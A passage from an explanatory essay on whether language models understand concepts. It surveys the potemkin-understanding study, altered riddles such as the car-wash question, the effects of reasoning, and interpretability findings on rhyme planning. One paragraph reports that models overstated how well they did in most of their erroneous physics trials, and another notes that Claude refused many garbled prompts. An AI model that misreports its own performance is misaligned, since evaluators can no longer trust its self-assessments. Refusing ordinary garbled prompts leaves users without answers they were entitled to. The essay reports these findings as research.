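The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues report 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. They doubled the classification figure so that guessing would score 1, so the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The table gives the undoubled figures. Its last column comes from another test, in which a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged which it was.

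| Model | Wrong in classification | Wrong in generation | Wrong in editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

Most of the differences between models in generation may be chance, because each model produced only one example per concept.

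These results extend the argument about fluency to definitions. The models defined nearly every concept correctly, so a correct definition gave little indication of whether they could use the concept. The assumption most favourable to definitions is that a model that got a definition wrong would always have failed at generation too. Even then, a correct definition would have been only 1.15 times as likely when the model could produce a valid example as when it couldn't. A chatbot's perfect recitation of ISO's definition of a robot is similarly weak evidence that it can apply the definition.

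### Objections to the potemkin study

The weakest part of the argument is the claim about people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to use them. Turing would have agreed, since he recommended the viva because people learn things parrot fashion. So a definition isn't really a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that we might not trust a student who only recites the quadratic formula until we had seen her apply it. They simulated larger keystones, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that these predicted success on ten further questions only modestly better than the definition alone. But getting all ten right is a hard standard, since a model that answers 90% of such questions correctly will do so only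 about a third of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had no human control group. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the same mistakes. That is plausible for rhyming "soft" with "out", but less so for giving an example of two psychological biases while avoiding a third, or for labeling a Reddit post on which the psychologists themselves may have disagreed. The LessWrong critic guesses that people would do better than the models but wants to see the figures. The critic also halves all three potemkin rates to undo the doubling, though Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate. The generation and editing rates should not be halved, since about 40% of those answers were wrong.

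Another objection is that the formal definition is too strict. Under it, a model that gets even one case wrong lacks the correct interpretation, but people make slips too. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model that can't answer in the required format may likewise still assign a higher probability to the correct completion. The constraints in the generation task could also have caused failures that had little to do with the concept.

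The objections weaken the conclusion that the models didn't understand, but they don't justify inferring from a chatbot's good definition that it has a good grasp of the concept. Queloz and Beckmann, like Brooks, consider that inference reliable for people but not for chatbots.

The last column of the table is useful because it requires no outside answer key. On average across nine models, 11% of the judgements conflicted with the example the same model had produced. Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model answer a standard exam question correctly, write related questions, answer those and grade its own answers. The reported rate was 0.62, again doubled, so about 31% of the grades were wrong if we count a grade as wrong when it disagrees with the model's own intended answer. They call this a lower bound on potemkins because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own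 mistake. In one example, Claude correctly said that people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. This is inconsistent, but Claude may have miscounted generations rather than misunderstood what cousins are.

### Newer models

The models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026, and no known study has repeated the test with the latest ones. Several related experiments suggest that the gap between stating a concept and applying it has narrowed in some cases but not disappeared.

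*CORE* (2025) reports that models usually recited mathematical concepts accurately but often failed to use them in exercises. For example, GPT-4o stated the rational root theorem correctly but then misapplied it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap in reasoning about other people. A model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know the contents of a sealed packet are mouldy, yet fail to predict that she will buy it. On one set of questions, a Llama model was right about mental states 99.4% of the time but about behaviour and judgement only 27.5% of the time. Across the models tested, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. Interventions recovered part of the lost accuracy. This is some evidence that a model can have knowledge it fails to apply, but the interventions may instead have supplied that knowledge.

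*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on a problem in which competing sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 18% to 33% of cases, depending on the instructions, but turned a description into correct action only once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, acted correctly in 7% to 26% of cases and did better at acting on what it could describe. Both are small, cheap models, so these figures are weak evidence about the best ones.

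Asking a model to check itself isn't a dependable substitute for a follow-up question. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave leading models problems set in worlds with different physical laws, including one in which force equals mass times velocity. In 22 of the 30 trials where a model made a mistake, it overstated how well it did. Thirty trials are few, but they suggest that an evaluator can't count on a model to be as honest as GPT-4o was when it answered "no" about its rhyme.

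### Producing and judging

A model's grasp of rhyme can be tested by having it write a line or judge one. People usually find judging easier, and a reader can recognise a bad sonnet without being able to write a good one. In 2023 Peter West and colleagues argued that the opposite may be true of generative models, a pattern they called the generative AI paradox. They found models that matched or exceeded people at producing text and images but did worse than people at answering questions about such work. If that held generally, a fluent sonnet about robots would be especially weak evidence that the model could tell a robot from a washing machine.

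Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, found a version of the reversal when they tested 53 models on two tasks in 30 languages, from English to Dzongkha. In the first task, a model translated English sentences into another language and back, and a panel of language models compared the result with the original. In the second, the model judged whether a sentence was grammatical. Models that translated competently were close to chance on the second task. The best reached a Matthews correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. This would correspond to 68% accuracy if half the sentences were faulty and the model made both kinds of error equally often, but the models mostly erred by accepting bad sentences.

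Burkert and colleagues describe a model that can write a Finnish paragraph like a native speaker's but accepts a word whose suffix has the wrong kind of vowel, an error they say a child would notice. Models scored low on their test partly because of how they built it. Linguists wrote sentences that test difficult points of grammar not found in English, then kept those that were hardest for current models. So the scores don't measure how well the models judge ordinary sentences, but they do show that a model can translate well and still fail on hard ones.

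Models can also be better at judging answers than at producing them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models both to judge whether particular answers were acceptable and to list all the acceptable answers. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.93 to 0.96 for judging on one kind of problem, but 0.26 and 0.08 lower, respectively, for listing. Each model did nearly as well at listing as at judging on one of the two simpler kinds of problem, but both were much worse at listing when the answers were computer code. Chatbots normally reason before replying, so users may see smaller gaps.

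Together, these results don't support a general rule that models write better than they judge, or judge better than they write. An evaluator has to test defining, producing and judging separately.

### Follow-ups to an answer about robots

The tasks in the potemkin study need only one change to work for robots. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that each concept has a single correct interpretation, but "robot" has none that everybody accepts. We can instead use the chatbot's own definition as the standard and check whether its other answers agree with it. Brooks's questions about the Frisbee were follow-ups of this kind.

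Suppose a chatbot writes a sonnet that, paraphrased, defines a robot as a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts on the physical world without a person steering it. An examiner could continue as follows.

1. "Which line of your sonnet tells the reader that something is not a robot?" If the chatbot points to a suitable line and explains it, the poem did contain an exclusion. If it admits that no line does this and offers a better one, the poem was a poor answer but the chatbot may understand the question well enough. An explanation that doesn't fit the line is a bad sign. A good explanation is only moderate evidence, because the chatbot could have invented it afterwards, as Brooks could have for his own poem.

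2. "Is a washing machine a robot by your definition, and why?" Either verdict can be right. The chatbot might say yes, because a modern machine weighs the load and adjusts the water, and admit that this makes the definition rather broad. Or it might say no, because the machine acts only on the contents of its drum and not on its surroundings. "No, a washing machine is a household appliance" agrees with most of Robohub's readers but makes no use of the definition, and a Roomba is a household appliance too.

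3. "What is the smallest change that would reverse your verdict?" This is the editing task. If the chatbot excluded the washing machine because it doesn't act on its surroundings, it might add an arm that finds dirty clothes on the floor and loads them. Giving the machine a face or a voice would show that it had gone back to the popular image of a robot.

4. "Describe a machine that is a robot by your definition, although most people wouldn't call it one." A stock example such as an industrial arm fails, because most people do call it a robot. An automatic door that detects somebody approaching and opens is a reasonable answer, if the chatbot can explain in what sense the door decides.

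5. In a new conversation, the examiner supplies the definition and the machine from the previous reply, and asks whether the machine is a robot. If the chatbot now says no without finding a fault in the example, it has contradicted itself in the way that GPT-4o did with about a third of its examples. The examiner should repeat this a few times, since one contradiction could come from the randomness in how chatbots choose words.

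6. "The arms that General Motors installed in 1961 couldn't sense anything. Weren't they robots?" This does the work of Turing's remark about Christmas. The chatbot can keep its definition and say that people called those arms robots loosely, or it can drop the requirement to sense and accept that more machines will then qualify. Agreeing that the arms were robots while leaving the definition as it was would repeat ChatGPT's mistake about Mr Pickwick.

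7. "But surely a robot has to have legs?" A chatbot that gives way to every objection would pass the previous question half the time by luck. Here it should refuse, and its reason should come from the definition. A Roomba senses, decides and acts on wheels.

8. "A customs officer has asked you the same thing. What would you change?" The officer has to classify the machine in front of her, so a good reply would replace vague words such as "decides" with features she can inspect, and would probably drop the verse. If the chatbot only makes the sonnet more formal, it has noticed a change of tone and missed the change of purpose. The earlier questions mainly test whether the chatbot can use the concept of a robot, whereas this one tests whether it grasps what the person asking wants to know.

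## Familiar questions with one detail changed

Asking a list of follow-up questions may take a long conversation, but a quicker test needs only one prompt. The examiner takes a question whose usual answer appears all over the web and changes one detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong. We can call the new version an *altered question*. A chatbot that still gives the usual answer is *pattern-matching*, which means it is responding to the familiar question that the prompt resembles instead of the one the examiner asked.

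### One riddle in two versions

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, used a riddle about two fathers and two sons who catch three fish in a day of fishing. One father says this is enough for them to have one each. How is that possible? The answer is that there are only three people: a man, his father and his son. The man is both a father and a son.

In the altered version they catch four fish, so the two fathers and two sons can simply be four people. Somebody who still answers "grandfather, father and son" is answering the original puzzle and has a fish left over. That answer is possible, since the father said only that there was enough, but it overlooks the obvious reading. Somebody who answers "four people" has probably taken the number of fish into account.

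The original riddle is a poor test because a chatbot could recite the solution. Suppose a respondent who works from the question solves 50% of original riddles and 80% of altered ones, roughly as the people in this study did, while a respondent who only recites familiar answers solves 95% of the originals and 10% of the altered ones. A right answer to an altered riddle then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 in favour of working from the question, which raises a 50% probability to 89%. A right answer to an original has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53, which lowers a 50% probability to 34%, so with these figures it is mild evidence that the respondent did not work the answer out.

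### Thirty altered riddles

Fascendini and colleagues at Princeton University collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to make a second version without the trick. They gave all 60 versions to nine language models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also had 100 adults each write answers to three original and three altered riddles, with no time limit.

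On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test, in which each model was given the first 40% of an original riddle and had to continue it word for word.

| Respondent | Originals right | Altered versions right | Originals recited almost exactly |
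|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | Not tested |

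Also as expected, most of the models' errors on the altered riddles (90.8%) came from treating the riddle as a trick question. People's errors on the original riddles were more mixed, and 57.6% came from taking the riddle literally.

The memory test links these errors to the training text. When a model's recitation of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. Bad writing in the altered versions does not easily explain this pattern on its own, because it would not hurt a model more on the riddles it remembered best.

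Fascendini and colleagues conclude that how a problem looks determines how models reason about it, and that they "think outside the box when the box is labeled as a riddle". This describes eight of the nine models well, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clear exception. It recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it did better than the human participants on both versions, so a model can memorize a riddle and still answer a changed version correctly.

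Many of the altered riddles also give the reader a reason to expect a trick. People don't normally ask "How is this possible?" about four people eating four fish. On Grice's account of conversation, a cooperative listener would assume the question had a point and look for something odd. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence of the models, that looking for a trick is statistically rational because riddles nearly always have one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this problem needed a trick. The reply seems fair, since most people gave the plain answer to the same misleading question.

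The scoring was fairly generous too. In another pair, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. The researchers still accepted answers that used the horse's name if the model said he left on the day Monday, because that explanation is possible, though unnecessary. The gap between the two versions was wider when they accepted only the intended answers.

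### Changed sentences, sums and puzzles

Researchers were looking for such shortcuts before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen showed that models asked whether one sentence follows from another often relied on superficial cues, such as shared words. A model relying on shared words would conclude from "the judge thanked the lawyer" that the lawyer thanked the judge. Later, in GSM-Symbolic, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models made more mistakes on school arithmetic problems when the numbers were changed or an irrelevant remark was added.

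Futrell and Mahowald accept that many earlier models relied on such shortcuts but deny that today's models rely purely on them. Some recent evidence from mathematics supports them. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of competition problems and found the leading models largely resilient, although Claude refused many of the garbled prompts. Models with freely downloadable weights did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%. But these changes affected only how the problems looked, and a model that copes with strange formatting can still miss a change that makes the usual answer wrong.

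In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the content of familiar problems. In one problem, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 kilometres apart, at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, and meet after 300 / 130 ≈ 2.3 hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, got the altered version wrong in both Chinese and English. Over 158 such pairs, o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered versions. The average fall across all the models tested was 52 percentage points.

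*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models solved nearly all of the originals, but the best of them, OpenAI's o3, solved only 60% of the altered versions, and GPT-4o solved 30%. Not every altered puzzle is fair. In one, a man calls his dog across a river on a hot day in heavy rain, and the dog arrives without a single wet hair and without using the bridge. The usual solution is that the river has frozen, which the heat makes unlikely. The intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. A model that answers "frozen" has ignored the weather, but a model may understand the question perfectly and still not think of a bald dog.

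How the researchers chose their questions also affects the error rates. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) instructs puzzle writers to check that large models still give the old answer, and to try another change if they don't. Puzzles chosen this way are useful for studying the error, but they can't show how often it happens. Fascendini and colleagues describe no such screening, so their figures are a better guide to altered riddles in general, though they come from only 30 riddles.

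### Whether to walk to the car wash

In February 2026, a simpler question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up by the company Opper AI, only five of 53 models answered correctly in repeated trials.

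This isn't an altered version of one famous question. It resembles a familiar type, in which someone asks how to travel a short distance and walking is the sensible answer. Li and colleagues checked whether models were treating it as that type. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared trips to the car wash with trips to a coffee shop. For each distance *d* they calculated a score from the probabilities the model gave to the two answers:

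s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. If a model takes into account that the car must be there, its score for the car wash should be negative at every distance, whatever it recommends for coffee. In all seven models they tested this way, the two scores instead rose and fell together:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant negative number. The need to bring the car pushed every model somewhat towards driving, but distance still had much the same effect as it did for coffee. Six of the seven models recommended walking for short distances and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. They would have correctly recommended driving to a car wash 5 kilometres away, but mainly because of the distance rather than because the car had to be there.

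The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave "drive" as its answer for the car wash at every distance, but its score also changed with distance. Even when the coffee was 10 metres away, its score of 0.9 only weakly favoured walking. Its δ was about −2.5, which puts the car wash at roughly −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 for driving. An examiner who asked only the viral question would have credited the model with noticing the changed detail, when that detail had only reversed a weak preference.

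Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing in pairs. They wrote 100 everyday scenarios in which an unstated condition makes the less convenient option necessary, then changed one fact in each to remove the condition, such as replacing a couch with a lamp. They measured *selectivity*, S = p_A − p_R, where p_A and p_R are how often the respondent chooses the less convenient option with and without the condition. A model that always chooses "drive" scores zero because the two rates are equal.

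Claude Opus 4.6 chose the less convenient option every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. GPT-5.4 chose it 92% of the time when it was necessary and 31% when it wasn't. The human raters' figures were 96% and 10%, a selectivity of 0.87, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher. This comparison favours people, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed. Still, the figures show that a right answer to an altered question can come from another habit, such as always choosing the cautious option. Models also still made the original kind of mistake. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

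The models usually have the knowledge they fail to use. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that could not work, such as plans to ignite a lighter 50 metres under water, padded with numbers that invited calculation. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the request 54.8% of the time. Models that failed could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it without the misleading task. *BrainBench* (2026), in which models averaged 40% on questions like the car wash one, offers the same explanation. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly found that models defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong model had failed, so their figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet the problem.

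### People miss changed details too

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although Noah built the ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares it with a riddle that language models have often got wrong. A father dies in a car crash, his injured son goes to hospital, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave that answer even when the prompt said that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. We don't infer from the Moses illusion that people can't understand questions, so we should be careful about inferring from the surgeon riddle that models can't.

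Models fall for Moses-type questions too. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 72% of them. One question asked which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, though the church is in Barcelona. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) used a method designed for people, in which the respondent either answers or says "wrong". ChatGPT objected more often when the question called Snoopy a cat than when it correctly called him a dog. The small model in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tended to miss a falsehood when the question took it for granted and asked about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France". When the prompt openly asserted the falsehood and asked for the truth, the model did not accept the falsehood.

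However, an altered riddle differs from the Moses question because its answer depends on the changed detail. Somebody who misses that detail gives the asker nothing useful, whereas somebody who answers "two" to the Moses question has probably told the asker what they wanted to know.

The Princeton experiment gives a more direct comparison, since people and models answered the same riddles. People made mistakes on 19.5% of the altered versions and models on 49.3%. But the conditions were not equal. People could take as long as they liked, while the researchers report that no model used a reasoning mode. The researchers also excluded the few answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so most of the people had no remembered solution to resist, while some of the models could recite the riddles word for word. People who had heard each original riddle many times would be a fairer control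 group. They might make considerably more mistakes, as the Moses illusion works best on stories people know well.

### Typing errors

A chatbot that gives the original answer might have noticed the change and treated it as a typo. Someone who sends a famous puzzle with one odd word may well want the famous answer, so giving it could show a good grasp of what the user probably meant.

Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This helped some models, such as o1, whose score on the altered problems rose from 30% to 41%, though it had scored 86% on the originals. The average gap between scores on the two versions shrank only from 52 to 47 points. But Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals fell from 82% to 44% with the instruction, and the researchers noticed that models often became pedantic,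 for example refusing to say whether a game was fair without a definition of "fair".

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, looked for the assumption directly in the text that models generate before answering. Some models did suppose that the prompt contained a typing or translation error. When one prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, the model treated that statement as a typing error. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B that altered maths problems contained no errors, its accuracy rose from 30% to 43% at best, compared with 73% on the original problems.

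So the objection explains some of the errors but apparently not most of them. It doesn't explain the errors on the car wash question, because there is no better-known question the user could have meant to type. A chatbot can also point out a possible mistake and answer both versions, as a helpful person would. Fascendini and colleagues prevented this by asking for one definitive answer, so an evaluator who wants to distinguish a polite correction from pattern-matching should omit that instruction.

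### When the altered version becomes familiar

An altered question works as a test only while its new answer is unfamiliar to the model. The car wash question spread widely on social media within days, and later models may have seen the question and its solution in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their models' scores. A model that has learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash is mentioned would give the wrong answer if asked whether to walk there to buy a gift card.

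Developers may also train models on altered questions deliberately. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), adding varied versions of problems to the training data is a common remedy for this kind of weakness. The training might teach a model to read more carefully in general, or it might only make a few hundred more questions familiar. To tell which happened, an evaluator has to write new alterations, keep them off the web, and include unaltered questions so that a model can't succeed by always assuming that something has changed.

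It is hard to say how much a problem must change to count as new. *Deflating Deflationism* points out that changing the names in a problem may leave it too close to the training text, and that people's test results also depend heavily on what they have practised.

### Whether reasoning first removes the error

A chatbot that reasons before it replies should be more likely to notice the change. The clearest evidence comes from models that can run with reasoning off or on. The table gives their accuracy on altered questions from two of the 2025 studies.

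| Model | Study | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jang and colleagues, puzzles | 73% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | Jang and colleagues, puzzles | 68% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jang and colleagues, puzzles | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | Jang and colleagues, puzzles | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yan and colleagues | 27% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yan and colleagues | 21% | 24% |

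In these tests, reasoning made little difference or did harm. Jang and colleagues describe a puzzle about rabbits that are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. Without reasoning, a model correctly answered that the number stays the same. With reasoning, it decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile and worked through the famous sequence of growing rabbit populations. Qwen3-32B rarely overlooked the altered conditions. Another model, acting as judge, found that Qwen3-32B's early working reflected them in 96% of attempts at the puzzles, yet its final answer was right only 37% of the time. In the Moses illusion, by contrast, people don't notice the false detail at all.

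Cutting the reasoning short raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered competition problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found a large advantage for reasoning on their altered puzzles. The reasoning model o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. But other differences between the models may explain some of the improvement. Later results don't settle whether reasoning helps either. When Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, selectivity changed by at most 0.013, although some of those models would have reasoned anyway. Wu and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 went along with an impossible request in 86% of the cases where it had recognised the problem. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't consistently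 beat others on logical tasks and tend to fall back on their usual approach even when the prompt asks them to adapt.

More specific instructions can greatly improve the answers. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times and got no right answers. When the prompt made the model set out the situation and the task before choosing, 85% of its answers were right. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the same instructions, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be there. But when these instructions were part of a longer prompt like those in commercial products, at most 30% of the answers were right. The model could evidently take the goal into account, but whether it did depended on the surrounding text.

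Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably remove the error, at least in the models tested so far. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which already have successors, and the newest models may make fewer of these mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the riddles shows that a large improvement is possible.

### A request for a sonnet as an altered question

Asking a chatbot to answer the editors' question in a sonnet is somewhat like giving it an altered riddle. Poems about robots are a familiar form, and they usually mention steel, tireless service and a longing to feel. If the prompt says that the editors want a definition, that detail makes the usual poem a wrong answer, just as the fourth fish makes the usual answer to the riddle wrong. A chatbot that matches the prompt to the familiar form will write the usual poem anyway. This mistake may be even more likely with a sonnet than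 with a riddle, because a sonnet also requires metre, rhyme and a turn of thought, and a line that satisfies all three can seem finished when it defines nothing. Nobody could excuse the mistake by treating the detail as a typing error, since people don't ask for a definition by accident.

But the riddle has a correct answer, "four people", which a marker can check in a second. Two good sonnets could define a robot differently, so that a washing machine counts as a robot under only one of the definitions, and a poem can be partly an answer and partly decoration. Writing a poem also doesn't rule out answering the question, as Brooks's poem shows, whereas someone answering the riddle has to choose between the trick solution and the plain one.

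Without an answer key, an evaluator can't simply mark a single poem right or wrong, but can still compare pairs of answers, as Li and colleagues did. If a chatbot writes much the same lines when asked to praise robots as when asked to define them, or when the prompt names a different machine, the question has had little effect on the answer. The evaluator must judge each poem by its own request. When Li and colleagues told a model judge about the hidden condition in one version of a scenario, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the other version as wrong.

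## What happens inside the model

Li and colleagues learned more about GPT-OSS-120B from the probabilities behind its answers than from the answers themselves. Other researchers examine the computation that produces those probabilities. In principle, they could learn from it whether a good answer came from understanding the question or from a familiar pattern, just as Block's readers learned from Jones's method that he was copying the grandmasters.

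Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that a model learns its own strategies during training, and that these are spread over billions of computations for every word it writes. Nobody designed these strategies, so the model's developers can't look them up, and researchers have to work them out.

### Features and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, its state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A *feature* is a pattern in those numbers that tracks a concept. It is usually a direction in the space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept.

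*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when a text named the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages, when a text described the bridge without naming it, and when the model received a picture of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

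A pattern can accompany a concept without having any effect on what the model writes. To check, researchers make an *intervention*, which means that they change the pattern while the model is running and see what happens to the output. If **x** is the model's state and **v** is the direction of the feature, they can replace **x** with

**x** + α**v**

where a positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. When researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

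Features are hard to find because, on the usual view, a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the model's state using a few active features from a set of millions. A feature may stop tracking its concept in unfamiliar text or reflect a statistical accident, and researchers may label it wrongly. If changing a feature alters the original model's output as predicted, that is much better evidence of what the feature does than its label.

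Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, got from a prompt to a response. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". They also found a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. But when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the answer depended on which state the question was about, as we would hope if the model understood the question.

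### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write until it reached the end of the line and only then pick a word that rhymed and made sense.

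Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write towards "habit" instead. The same kind of change at any other word had no effect on the ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One of the successes they print ends with "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

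The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for making comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". MIT News's description of a program that attends only to the next word is therefore wrong about this couplet, even though the model wrote it one word at a time.

Both form and content seem to have influenced the choice of "rabbit". The sound of "grab it" activated features for the rhyme, which activated the two candidates, and the mention of a carrot presumably made "rabbit" more likely. But once the model has an ending, the rest of the line has to lead up to it, so the need for a rhyme can determine what a poem says. For example, in a couplet about "a bot named Claude", the model without intervention completed the rhyme by writing that the bot's responses "were never flawed". With "green" inserted, the bot "tried to be helpful and green",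 and with "rabbit" it "loved to chat like a rabbit". All three lines are fluent and on the subject, but their content depends heavily on the last word.

The same thing could happen in a sonnet about robots. "Steel" rhymes with "feel", and a chatbot that chose those two endings first would easily end up writing about the robot that longs for feelings, whatever the editors had asked. Nobody seems to have tested this guess. Human poets also choose rhymes in advance, but Brooks appears to have put content first at least once, when he kept his "object libraries" and accepted a clumsy rhyme.

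The evidence for planning is fairly narrow. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans. Their printed examples are couplets, whereas in a Shakespearean sonnet, twelve of the fourteen lines rhyme with a line two places away.

Research on other models suggests that planning depends on model size. *What's the plan?* (2026) used simpler methods on a wider range of models and found that an intervention could change the rhyme or the answer to a question. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the larger Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, chose a rhyme in advance but did not prepare for it in the words in between. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that signs of a planned rhyme at the line break appear only as Qwen, Gemma and Llama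 models get larger.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports the opposite result for small open models. Across 8,640 lines of verse, changing a model's internal state at the line break had no effect on the rhyme, which these models chose only when they reached it. By the paper's estimate, Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times their size, so larger models may still plan.

Rhyme may also be an unusually easy case for detecting planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) argues that small models have distinct features for rhyming sounds because the web contains so many poems and nursery rhymes. The same search found no comparable groups of features for types of computer code or for cooking. The models might plan in those subjects too, but this method couldn't locate the plan. It would therefore be risky to assume that a model plans a definition the way it plans a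 rhyme.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues' other example, 36 + 59, has a single correct answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

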